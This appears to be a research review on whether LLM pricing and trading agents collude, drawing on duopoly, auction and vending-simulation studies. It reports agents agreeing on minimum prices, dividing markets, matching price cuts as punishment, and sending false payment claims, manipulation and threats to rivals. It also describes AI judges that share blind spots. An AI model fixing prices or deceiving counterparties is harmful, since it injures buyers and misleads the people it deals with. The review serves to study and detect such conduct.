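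In the run that the paper describes in detail, the agent without the data guessed 1.60 at the start and stayed there. Its rival tried a higher price, got no response and eventually settled at 1.55, close to 1.53, its best reply to 1.60. Both prices were above the Nash level, but the rival was taking advantage of the other agent's fixed price.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented prices from settling. The researchers first trained pairs of Q-learners together, then matched one from each pair with a DeepSeek agent. The two prices did not stay close together for 100 rounds in any of the 20 runs. The DeepSeek agent would hold a steady price, which it described in its notes as a way to encourage cooperation, while the Q-learner jumped between prices. The DeepSeek agent then cut its price in response. A Q-learner trained only against another Q-learner has had little chance to learn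 what a patient, steady rival will do, so its table may be a poor guide to pricing against one.

Differences between agents do not always lower prices. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family settled at 1.78, almost as high as two copies of the larger model did, though they took more than twice as long to get there. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

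### High prices that look like mistakes

The researchers also repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, and its prices are hard to explain as good strategy. Two patient agents settled at 2.31, which is 57% above the Nash price and far above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, each earned about 24 per round, barely more than the 22.3 they would have earned at the Nash price. Two myopic agents averaged 1.05, just above cost, though either could have earned much more that round by charging more.

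Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found even wider differences between models. Their agents saw only the previous round's prices and their own cumulative profit, so they had less to learn from than those of Fish and colleagues. In typical three-seller markets, where the Nash price is 1.37 and the monopoly price 2.00, prices developed as follows:

| Model | Price path over 300 rounds |
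|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Close to the monopoly price within 20 rounds, then stable |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Settled just below the monopoly price |
| GPT-5 | Price war midway, then a recovery to above Nash |
| Mistral 7B | Close to Nash |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | Fell to unit cost |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Fell well below unit cost |

Each path comes from a single run. Sonnet's run was better than its average over three runs with the same prompt, which was about 40% of the extra profit available from collusion. Those three runs varied widely. Still, pricing without messages differed between models. The proprietary models generally priced above the competitive level, while most of the small open models lost money or earned less than they would have by competing.

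### Would a rival punish a price cut?

Two agents may both charge 1.80 because each expects the other to punish a price cut, or because neither has discovered that a price cut would increase its profit. Only the first case is collusion, although the average price is the same in both.

Prices that move together are not enough to show collusion, because a seller that cares only about the current round also follows its rival's price. In the worked duopoly, such a seller's best price falls by 0.25 for every unit the rival's price falls. Fish and colleagues found that a GPT-4 agent tended to charge more after its rival had charged more, by 0.10 per unit with the profit prompt and 0.02 with the undercutting prompt. They read this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But when Tran and Yu told agents based on the open model gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current round, the same calculation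 gave 0.21, about twice the GPT-4 figure with the profit prompt.

They therefore designed an audit that tests enforcement directly:

1. Run a market and save its state, including the agents' histories and notes.
2. Copy it. In one copy, force one seller to charge 10% less for a single round, and leave the other copy alone.
3. Continue both copies with the same random seeds, so that differences come from the forced cut as far as possible.
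4. Compare the rival's next price in the two copies, and divide the difference by the size of the cut.
5. Compare this response with that of a seller that simply maximises its current profit, and check whether the cut paid off over the following rounds.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63. A rival that ignores the cut stays at 1.81, a response of 0. A rival that makes its best reply, the price that maximises its current profit, drops to about 1.73, a response of 0.43. A rival that matches the cut goes to 1.63, a response of 1. The seller that cut its price gains 0.18 rounds' worth of Nash profit if the rival ignores the cut, gains nothing if the rival makes its best reply, and loses 0.24 rounds' worth if the rival matches the cut for one round. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it is clearly larger than a best reply and the cut isn't profitable.

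The audit detects punishment when it occurs. Tran and Yu told agents based on Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the Nash price for one round. The audit measured a response of 1.72, and cutting the price lost money.

Of nine models that received no such instruction, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. The others included six open models whose price indices ranged from 0.26 to 2.02. A regulator looking only at prices could have taken several of them for cartels, but when one agent cut its price, its rivals lowered theirs no more than a best reply would, or no more than agents told to ignore the future did.

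Many of these prices also depended on the currency. If the cost, the prices and what customers are willing to pay all rise tenfold, the incentives stay the same, so a seller that understands the market should keep the same price index. The index changed in six of the seven setups that Tran and Yu tested this way. For Phi-4, it fell from 0.85 to −0.09. These agents seem to choose prices partly because the numbers look reasonable.

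GPT-5.2 behaved differently, and its response to a forced 10% price cut averaged 1.01, against 0.37 for a best reply. Some of its plans included an explicit rule to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". When it was told to maximise only current profit, its response was 0.45, close to a best reply.

Tran and Yu then returned to a market where two GPT-5.2 agents had settled at 1.81 and changed only the agents' goal. The agents had the same history and the same written plan to match cuts, but now they followed a cut by only 0.40 on average. So the matching depended on the agents valuing the future, as it should if matching is a form of enforcement. This test used a single market and four forced cuts.

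Most pairs of GPT-5.2 agents were willing to punish and so could have enforced a profitable price, but only two of the eight markets reached stable, cartel-like prices. Those two had indices of 0.75 and 0.88 and profits about one and a half times the Nash level. Another pair settled far above the monopoly price and earned only 61% of the Nash profit. In the other five markets, prices were low, uneven or still falling after 100 rounds. Average profit across all eight markets was not significantly above the Nash level.

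Tran and Yu didn't audit GPT-4 or test the DeepSeek agents in a pricing market, so their results don't show whether agents enforced the earlier high prices by punishing price cuts. A test that cuts the price for one round could also miss agents that punish only repeated cheating. OpenAI has since released newer models, such as GPT-5.5, which Tran and Yu tested only in a trading market, where it played almost exactly the competitive strategy.

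Tran and Yu's most direct evidence that prices can mislead comes from small models they trained by rewarding profitable choices. One agent practised against a rival that copied its last price, and learned to keep its price high. Another practised against a rival that often undercut it, and learned to match the cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned about one and a half times the Nash profit. When one copy in each pair was forced to cut its price by 10%, the first agent's copy ignored the cut, which made it profitable, while the second agent's copy matched it in full, which made it unprofitable. Even this enforcement was fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

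### How much room is left for talk

Some of these agents already set such high prices without messages that there is little room for talk to raise them. Two patient DeepSeek agents could add only 0.27 to their price index by moving to the monopoly price, and three such agents could add nothing. So if talk raised agents' prices less than it raises people's, that wouldn't show that agents were worse at using it. Markets of four or five agents would give a better test, as would a model or prompt that starts near the Nash price.

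Talking could lower prices while making collusion more profitable. If two GPT-5-mini agents charging 2.31 used messages to agree on the monopoly price of 1.92, each would earn about 40% more and buyers would pay less. Someone who recorded only the price would conclude that talking had made the market more competitive. Experiments on AI agents therefore need to report profits as well as prices. This matters less in experiments with people, whose prices usually start low when they cannot talk.

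When agents that cannot send messages set prices by habit, letting them communicate might change how they respond to each other without changing what they charge. Two agents that both charge 2.00 because it is a round number have no defence against a rival that learns to undercut them. If they agree on 2.00 and say how they will respond to cheating, the price stays the same but may survive an attempt to undercut it. To detect this change, researchers would have to run the audit both with and without messages. Agents like GPT-5.2 already match price cuts but often miss the profitable price, so messages would more likely help them agree on a price.

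## Experiments that give AI sellers a message channel

Six research teams have let LLM agents message their competitors in a simulated market. Five have reported results, and their results conflict. GPT-4 sellers used the channel to reach the monopoly price. Gemini sellers in the same market charged less when they could talk. In a trading market, pairs of agents running on a small open model kept proposing to work together and lost money.

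### One duopoly, three models

Han and colleagues used the duopoly from the worked example, where the Nash price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. Both sellers ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and started with a price equal to their cost of 2. The prompt encouraged them to try different prices in search of more profit. In the version with messages, the sellers could also chat before each round, and the prompt gave "Smart agents are awesome!" as an example message.

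The silent sellers settled on a price of around 7. The talking sellers openly discussed pricing within 20 rounds and charged close to 8 after about 1,000 rounds. Talking raised the price index from 0.5 to nearly 1. Sellers gained little, since each earns 3,600 per round at a price of 8 and 3,500 at 7, but buyers paid 14% more per unit.

Talk also made collusion form faster. Han and colleagues called collusion stable when prices stayed between 6 and 8 for 100 rounds and changed by less than 0.5 on average. A stable period began within 50 rounds with messages, compared with more than 300 without them. But the talking sellers' prices varied more, as the sellers kept trying small changes and often announced them first. Han and colleagues think these announcements built trust, so that a seller didn't mistake its rival's experiment for the start of a price war. When the researchers closed the channel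 partway through a copy of the run, prices immediately became smoother. But closing the channel blocked every message, so the test doesn't show whether the announcements built trust.

These results rest on two silent runs and a single talking run. *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports five runs in each condition. Without messages, prices again settled at around 7, this time by about round 400. With messages, sellers made price agreements within the first 30 rounds. They agreed on a price range at first and a specific price later, and prices ended up near 8.

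Five runs make luck a less likely explanation, although the main charts show only one run of each kind and every agent used the same version of GPT-4. The stopping rule could also have exaggerated the difference. A simulation ended after 1,200 rounds, or earlier if the two prices stayed close together in the collusive range for 200 rounds, so silent sellers who settled at 7 early may have had less time to raise their prices. This is probably a minor problem, since Han and colleagues' silent sellers stayed near 7 in runs of 800 rounds.

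Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, put two other models into the same duopoly. Both researchers work at CADE, Brazil's competition authority. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with prompts in English and Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, with prompts in Portuguese. Agents with the channel could discuss anything that might increase their profit. The fairest comparison is with silent agents that had the same encouragement to explore prices:

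| Agents | Median prices, silent | Median prices, messages | Joint profit per round, silent | Joint profit per round, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 6,743 | 6,170 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 7,115 | 5,458 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 6,621 | 6,198 |

Joint profit was lower with messages in all three cases, and was below 6,400, the amount two sellers earn together at the Nash price. Messages helped the Sabiá-3 sellers only by evening out their profits. They earned nearly the same with messages, whereas without messages one seller charged far too much and earned half as much as its rival.

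Neves and Bussmann describe these results differently in their text. They write that the Portuguese Gemini agents did better than the English ones when they could communicate, and that prices were above the competitive level in every scenario. Their sales figures support the table instead. The Portuguese Gemini agents sold a median of 951 and 805 units per round, close to the 954 and 807 that the demand formula gives at the table's median prices.

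The English messages may explain why talk didn't help. By round 17, the two Gemini sellers had agreed to raise their prices by 5 to 10 cents at a time, or slightly more if the seller explained the change afterwards. Neither proposed a target price in the published excerpts, and in round 119 one wrote that "explicit collusion is off the table". Neves and Bussmann report that talking sellers took about 150 rounds to get above the Nash price, longer than silent ones. The medians cover the whole run, including this slow start, so they may understate the final prices. The slow start can't fully explain the Portuguese Gemini result, because those sellers charged less than 6 in at least half of all rounds.

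The main weakness is that each row compares one run with another. Neves and Bussmann chose runs they considered representative, and they don't report how much prices varied between runs. Their results are a reason to doubt that every model would do what GPT-4 did, but they aren't strong evidence that talk lowers prices.

### Agreement without profit

In these duopolies, a formula decides how much buyers purchase at any price, but Agrawal and colleagues gave the buyers agents too. At the end of each round, their double auction matches the highest bids from five buyers with the lowest asks from five sellers. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the pair trades at the midpoint, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 lead to a trade at $93. Each buyer and seller can trade at most one lot of metal per round, which costs the seller $80 and is worth $100 to the buyer.

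All ten agents ran on GPT-4.1. Sellers had instructions to earn as much as possible by the end of round 30 and to balance high margins against the need to make trades. Opening bids were between $80 and $85 and opening asks between $95 and $100, so nobody could trade until buyers raised their bids, sellers lowered their asks, or both. The first two rows below give averages over ten sessions per condition, with 95% confidence intervals, and the last two are estimates calculated from those averages.

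| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) |
| Sellers' total profit | $612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) | $450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) |
| Lots traded, out of a possible 150 | about 79 | about 43 |
| Buyers' total gain | about $980 | about $410 |

Sellers who could talk made more on each lot but seem to have sold far fewer. At an average price of $90.52, a seller earns $10.52 per lot, so a total profit of $450.60 implies about 43 sales. The same calculation gives about 79 sales without messages. The sellers who could talk kept their asks high, and the asks moved closer together during the session. But buyers could refuse to pay, and each round without a trade was a lost sale. Sellers turned more of their high asks into profit toward the end, but not enough to make up for the earlier losses.

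If these estimates are roughly right, the channel hurt both sides, buyers more than sellers. Comparing only trade prices would miss most of the harm, because it leaves out the trades that never happened.

These results are uncertain because each condition had only ten sessions, and both pairs of intervals overlap. Judging by the intervals' widths, a price difference this large would occur about one time in fifteen if messages had no effect, and a profit difference this large about one time in four. The evidence that sellers who could exchange messages posted higher asks and coordinated more is stronger than the evidence on their profits.

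The evidence for coordination comes partly from scores GPT-4.1-mini gave each seller's private reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues had it score 500 rounds ten times each, and it gave nearly the same scores each time. This shows that the scores are consistent, but not that they measure collusion. A seller that has just read messages from four others will naturally mention them in its reasoning, which could raise its score even if its price doesn't change.

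The competitive price is also less clear here than in the duopoly. Agrawal and colleagues use $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But when five buyers and five sellers can each trade one lot, any price from $80 to $100 lets all of them trade. A price above $90 could mean that sellers colluded, or that they bargained harder than the buyers.

Agrawal and colleagues varied the sellers' model in another set of sessions with the channel open. Some buyers in these sessions also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

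| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $602.57 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638.31 |
| Five Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536.31 |

The mixed group had the highest average profit, but the profit intervals overlap here too, so the ranking could be due to chance. The group's asks were further apart for the first third of the session. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to make a trade, which may have helped the group sell more. The group's trade prices were also slightly below $90.

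Across the two tables, changing the buyers appears to have affected the sellers' profit about as much as closing the channel did. With the channel open, five GPT-4.1 sellers earned $450.60 against GPT-4.1 buyers and $602.57 when some buyers ran on Claude.

Tran and Yu found a more extreme case of agreement without profit in a trading market. Two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and then decide how much to buy or sell. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price based on the total of all orders. If the asset is valuable and both informed traders buy a lot, they push up the price they pay, so they earn the most together if each limits its orders.

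Tran and Yu gave pairs of traders running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a channel for one message of up to 30 words per period. They told the traders in the prompt that messages did not affect prices or profits. Each condition had 40 sessions of 200 periods, making this the largest of the experiments with published results. Competing traders each order 0.71 units for every unit of the asset's value, while traders in a cartel each order 0.53.

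When the traders could see each other's past orders, they ordered about 0.96 units per unit of value without messages and about 1.86 with them. Even the lower figure was more aggressive than competitors should trade. On the paper's collusion index, where competition scores 0 and a cartel scores 1, messages lowered the score from −1.42 to −6.54. The traders roughly broke even without messages, but with them they lost, on average, about 15 times what they would have earned by competing. The pattern was the same when they saw only the total of all orders, with the index falling from −1.16 to −4.83.

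Yet the messages sounded collusive. Tran and Yu had a model label a random sample of 300 messages, and excluded those that said the asset was worth zero, since trading then offered no gain. Of the remaining 236, 84% proposed acting together, but 54% proposed trading more and only 10% proposed trading less. One trader wrote, "I see V is high. Let's coordinate on buying", where V is the asset's value. If two traders follow this advice, they drive up their own costs.

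None of the labeled Qwen messages threatened to respond to cheating. Mistral-7B, another small model, proposed acting together in only 16% of its messages. Some of them made an order depend on what the rival did, but these were mostly taunts or plans to do the opposite, and none threatened to punish a trader for ordering more than agreed. Tran and Yu's enforcement audit found no sign of punishment in the traders' orders either.

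These agents traded poorly even without messages, so the result is little evidence of what a more capable model would do with the same channel. Tran and Yu never tested a message channel with GPT-5.2, the only model that punished price cuts without instructions or extra training to do so.

### Larger groups and newer models

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed in a Bertrand market. Each agent had a wholesale cost of 10 and aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", proposing to divide the market as well as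 keep prices up.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. If it is, removing direct communication changed how the agents colluded but did not stop them.

Anthropic did not publish the prices in either condition, so it is unknown whether the channel raised them. Its account also leaves out profits, the number of runs, the demand formula, the full prompt and the model the agents used. The matching prices are hard to interpret without knowing their level. Competing sellers with identical costs and products should also charge the same price, since customers would leave anyone who charged more. The agents were competing fiercely if they all charged 10.01, but probably not if they all charged 15.

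Agents that share a model may also reach the same price because they reason alike, without responding to one another. In a separate Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic attributes this to agents with the same model and similar instructions making similar choices.

The same tendency can break up cooperation. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time. No agent had a cooperating partner to exploit, so their rewards fell sharply. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened or how the agents played without communication, so it isn't clear whether talking helped them cooperate before they defected.

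Lee's Bertrand_AI dataset could provide the missing prices. It repeats, with AI sellers, Lee's earlier experiment in which groups of three people kept prices up only if they could text before every round. It tests six chat frequencies. Half of the groups consist of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other half consist of three separate sessions of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each combination of condition and team has 20 groups, for a total of 240. The number of observations implies that each group played 30 rounds, ten more than the human groups. For every round, the files record each seller's price and profit, the full text of any messages, and each agent's one-sentence reason for its price. The data's description dates the runs to March and April 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.6 existed, so the year should probably be 2026.

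Lee has released the data without a summary of the results, and no paper appears to be available. Analyzing the files could show whether AI sellers also need constant contact. The comparison between mixed and identical teams will be harder to interpret, because every identical team uses Gemini. If those teams charge more, it could be because their members are alike or because Gemini charges more than Claude and GPT-4o do.

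### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Market and agents | Runs per condition | Without messages | With messages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Price duopoly, GPT-4 | 2 silent, 1 talking | Price around 7 | Price close to 8 | A single talking run |
| Wu and colleagues | Same duopoly, GPT-4 | 5 | Price around 7 | Price near 8 | One early model |
| Neves and Bussmann | Same duopoly, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3 | 1 reported | Median prices from 7.01 to 8.90 | Median prices from 4.95 to 7.21 | Results rest on selected runs |
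| Agrawal and colleagues | Double auction, five GPT-4.1 sellers and five buyers | 10 | Trade price $87.71, profit $612.82 | Trade price $90.52, profit $450.60 | Too few sessions to be sure of either difference |
| Anthropic | Price-setting, three to eight agents | Not published | Prices match to the penny | Agreed minimum prices by round 3 | No price levels |
| Tran and Yu | Trading, two Qwen3-8B traders who see each other's orders | 40 | Collusion index −1.42 | Collusion index −6.54 | A weak model that overtrades even in silence |
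| Lee | Price-setting, three sellers using Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini | 20 | No published results | No published results | No analysis of the data |

The only clear price increases come from GPT-4 in one duopoly. Agents proposed or discussed coordination in every experiment with published results, but that was not enough to raise their profits. GPT-4's price index rose from 0.5 to nearly 1, similar to the rise from 0.31 to 0.93 when Harrington and colleagues let pairs of identical student sellers chat.

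### Differences between models

Agents have to know what to agree on to profit from an agreement. GPT-4 sellers eventually found the monopoly price, after hundreds of rounds. The Qwen traders agreed to do the opposite of what would have been profitable. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, so a message channel may become more dangerous to buyers as models improve.

The duopoly experiments offer the best comparison between models because they used the same costs and demand. GPT-4 raised its prices when it could talk, while Gemini and Sabiá-3 earned less. But Neves and Bussmann also rewrote the software, translated some of the prompts and reported one run per condition, so something other than the model could explain the difference.

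Models also differ in how often they collude. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 13 models in an auction where agents could communicate. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 was at 36% and GPT-4o at 23%.

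This ranking doesn't simply follow ability. The smaller o4-mini scored 62%, while o3, which also judged its own games, scored 51%. The scores measure how collusive the conduct looked to a reader of the logs, and the Qwen traders show that agents can sound collusive while losing money. A low-scoring model might also be keeping prices high without saying anything incriminating.

### Differences between markets

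In the duopoly, a formula determines demand, so a seller that raises its price always keeps some customers. The buyers in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment could hold out for a better deal. All five sellers were also needed for all five buyers to trade, so a seller had little to gain by undercutting the others. The main competition was between the sellers as a group and the buyers as a group. In that setting, talk among sellers works less like a cartel preventing price cuts and more like a strike, which can fail if the buyers are patient.

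It also matters what the agents must agree to do to profit. Agreeing to charge more is an obvious idea, and a model's training data will include many discussions of price-fixing. In Tran and Yu's market, traders gain by holding back on a good opportunity, which is less intuitive. A pricing market would be a fairer test of whether Qwen can use a message channel.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that silent agents priced closer to the competitive level in groups of four or five, so talk also has more room to raise prices there. Talk might therefore do the most harm in these larger groups, but there is the least evidence on them. Of the experiments here, only Anthropic's and Lee's put more than two sellers in a pricing market, and neither has published prices.

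### The channel as a hint

Giving sellers a message channel changes their prompt as well as what they can send. A model may therefore take the channel as a hint to collude, as Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to do. Their prompt also required sellers with the channel to plan a message before writing it, which gave those sellers an extra reason to think about the others.

If the hint causes most of the price increase, agents might raise their prices even if no messages arrived. Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. When Agrawal and colleagues added a threat from the seller's boss to the prompt, the average trade price rose to $96.26, a bigger increase than opening the channel caused.

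Some results suggest that a hint in the prompt doesn't fully explain the rise in prices. When Wu and colleagues openly encouraged sellers to cooperate, the sellers signaled cooperation from their first messages, and their prices rose faster and fluctuated less than those of sellers with an ordinary channel. Wu and colleagues take the slower rise with the ordinary channel as a sign that those sellers worked out the benefits of cooperating as they talked. The difference does show that the ordinary prompt pushed sellers less than open encouragement did, but a weak hint could also produce a slow rise. The Gemini results also suggest that a hint isn't a full explanation, since a prompt that encouraged discussion of how to increase profit was followed by lower prices.

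*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* offers more direct evidence that the messages matter, though it studies simple repeated games rather than markets. Across four games, communication reduced how often agents changed their choice between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of 96 combinations of model, game and context, 71 showed a steadying effect that held after statistical correction, while five showed the opposite. In tests with a Qwen model, both the strategic content of a message and the fact that it came from the partner helped make choices more predictable, and the mere presence of text was not enough to explain the effect. However, steadier choices aren't necessarily more collusive, and GPT-4's prices in the duopoly became less steady when the sellers could talk.

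The distinction may not matter much to a firm deciding whether to give its pricing agent a channel to competitors, because the hint comes with the channel. But it matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to filter or read the messages, because a filter can't remove an idea that the agent got from its own instructions.

None of the six teams describes a condition that separates the effect of the messages from the effect of the prompt. An experiment could give every seller the same prompt and the same message box, but deliver the messages in only half of the markets. If prices rose equally in both halves, the prompt would be the cause. A second control could deliver real messages from a different market, so that sellers still read collusive language but can't reach an agreement with the rival they face.

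## What AI agents write to rivals in open-ended simulations

In the experiments with a message channel, agents did little except trade and set prices, so they had little else to write to rivals about. Agents that run a whole simulated business have other reasons to write, so their messages give a better idea of how often agents propose collusion when nobody has suggested it.

The largest collection of messages between rival AI agents in open-ended simulations comes from Vending-Bench Arena, built by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Several agents, usually four, each run a vending machine at the same location in San Francisco for a simulated year. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 models sent one another in 20 of these year-long simulations.

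Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes out of business if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. It orders stock from suppliers, sets its own retail prices and can see its rivals' prices and stock. Agents can also send each other messages, money or goods. There is no group chat, so an agent trying to form a four-way cartel has to write to each rival separately. The instructions tell agents to run their business profitably. Li and colleagues searched the 52 of 58 archived sets of instructions that a program could read and found no terms related to deception or collusion.

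Some agents proposed collusion. One running on Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a Gemini 3 Pro agent to say that it and two other operators had "been talking about coordinating pricing". It suggested charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. In its private reasoning, it listed the email as a task for the day, alongside placing a stock order.

### Sorting 2,583 emails

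Li and colleagues call an email misaligned if it contains a threat, a proposal or hint to collude, manipulation, or a false factual claim. They looked for these in three stages:

1. A judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each email and sorted it using a written codebook. It didn't know which models had sent and received the email.
2. The judge listed the email's factual claims, and an ordinary program checked them against the simulator's records. If an agent claimed to have made a payment that it never made, the email counted as a false claim, however innocent it looked.
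3. A separate judge read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before it sent the email, without seeing the email itself, and looked for signs of intent.

The codebook counts coordination on selling as collusion and coordination on buying as ordinary cooperation. Pooling an order to get cans for $1.45 instead of $1.80 is ordinary cooperation, because four vending machines have no power over a large supplier. If two agents agree to sell Coke for $3.00, that is collusion, because they share customers. An agent that announces it will raise its Coke price next week is also hinting at collusion, since a rival could take this as an invitation to raise its price too.

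| Type of email | Number | Share of all emails |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claims | 211 | 8.2% |
| Proposals or hints to collude | about 68 | 2.6% |
| Manipulation and threats | about 46 | 1.8% |
| All misaligned emails | 325 | 12.6% |

Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulated years, and 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one. Collusion made up only about 21% of these emails. This may be an undercount, because emails with a false claim were counted as lies, whatever category the first judge had chosen. A price-fixing proposal that contained a false claim could therefore be left out of the collusion figure.

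Most of the false claims were about payments or deliveries that hadn't happened. It is unclear how many were deliberate. Agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims with their own banking tool, and in 73% of cases they had looked at their transactions within the previous simulated day. But in the 131 false-claim emails with available reasoning, the agents' reasoning never showed a plan to deceive. Of the 87 other misaligned emails, 33 showed clear intent, mostly to collude.

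Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied the same simulation, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that misconduct such as colluding on prices "was not an accident". Li and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of intent for price-fixing than for false claims, but their counts of intent are minimums because the summaries may leave out part of an agent's reasoning.

### How reliable are AI judges?

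To test the first judge, a member of Li's team labeled 50 emails by hand. The judge's labels matched 46 of these, or 92%. But most emails are harmless, so a judge could score well while flagging almost nothing. The published error rates imply that the person labeled seven emails as misaligned, and that the judge flagged four of those and wrongly flagged one of the other 43.

If the judge makes the same errors across the whole collection, the true share of misaligned emails is

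(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (12.58 − 2.33) / (57.14 − 2.33) ≈ 18.7%

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6.7% to 55.7%, because 50 emails are too few to measure the error rates well. The adjustment is also rough because the person labeled only the text, while the final count includes claims that the program found to be false.

Li and colleagues then repeated the whole process with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra as judges. Gemini flagged 298 emails and GPT flagged 268, compared with 325 for Claude. The judges differed more over which emails to flag than over how many. Of the 428 emails that at least one judge flagged, all three flagged only 192. Most disagreements arose because one judge missed a factual claim that another had found.

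AI judges can all agree and still be wrong. On the 50 hand-labeled emails, all three judges flagged the same emails as misaligned, and all of them missed the same three misaligned emails. Using several judges helps catch errors that only one model makes, but not errors that they all share.

### What came before a misaligned email

The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails from the same rival had been misaligned, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. When Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the odds were still 1.42 times as high, so a few badly behaved agents writing to each other don't fully explain the pattern.

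This doesn't necessarily mean that one proposal to fix prices leads to another. Most misaligned emails contained false claims, and two agents arguing about a missing payment could both get the facts wrong. The codebook also counts accepting a price proposal as collusion, but treats a vague or evasive reply as neutral. Some of the increase may therefore come from agents agreeing to a rival's plan.

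Agents with little stock were also more likely to send misaligned emails, though the evidence was weaker with the other two judges. The increase came mainly from manipulation, and there was no sign that low stock led to more collusion or threats.

Misaligned emails became less common over the year, with the odds falling by about 10% every 30 days, or roughly three quarters in total. If 20% of an agent's emails were misaligned at the start, about 6% would be at the end. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people often cheat more as the end of a game approaches. Bankruptcies may have removed some of the worst agents, but the decline also appeared within individual agents. Agents may have tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine. Those that had already agreed on prices may also have had less need to discuss them, so fewer emails about collusion wouldn't necessarily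 mean less collusion.

### An auction with much more collusion

Collusion seems far more common in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, the 2025 LessWrong post that ranked 13 models. The share of auction games that scored at least 7 out of 10 for illegal conduct ranged from 19% to 75% across models.

Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all LLM agents, and lasted eight rounds. Agents could see past trades but not their rivals' current offers. The prompt compared the chat to WhatsApp and explained how to send messages, but not what to use them for. Agents could stay silent by sending an empty message, but many wrote things like "Let's rotate who gets the high bid" or gave each seller an exact price to ask.

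The auction's percentages are shares of games, while the 2.6% from the vending simulation is a share of emails. A low rate per message can go with a high rate per game. If each of the six agents sent one message per round, a game would contain 48 messages. If 2.6% of those were collusive, independently of one another, 72% of games would contain at least one collusive message, though a single message might not earn a score of 7. In the vending simulation, emails involving collusion, manipulation or threats appeared in 17 of the 20 simulated years.

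Agents in the auction also had less to talk about, because they only chose prices and had no deliveries to follow up on or suppliers to recommend. Sellers couldn't see each other's current offers, so a message was the only way to learn what a rival was about to charge, whereas a vending agent can look at its rivals' prices.

The prompt may have contributed too. It told each agent to maximize its total profit and described it as "solely" an execution algorithm, with a separate system handling risk checks. An agent could take this to mean that someone else would make sure its trades were legal. The vending agents, by contrast, ran the whole business themselves. Nobody has tested the effect of this wording by changing it while keeping the auction the same.

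The two studies also used their judges differently. In the vending study, the judge classified individual emails and had to label an email neutral when a possible hint was unclear. In the auction study, o3 scored whole games for evidence of anticompetitive conduct, and no other judge checked its scores.

Some of o3's high scores are questionable. It gave a Grok 3 Beta seller 9 out of 10 for repeatedly agreeing on prices with a buyer, including the message "Please bid 55 to ensure our trade." Such a deal may get around the rules of a sealed-bid auction, but agreeing on a price with a customer is also normal business. In a separate set of games where sellers couldn't message each other, a DeepSeek R1 seller arranged a trade with a buyer at 32 in order to "undercut others". o3 gave this 10 out of 10, although sellers in a cartel try to avoid undercutting each other. The percentages therefore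 don't measure the share of games in which sellers fixed prices.

### Which models propose collusion

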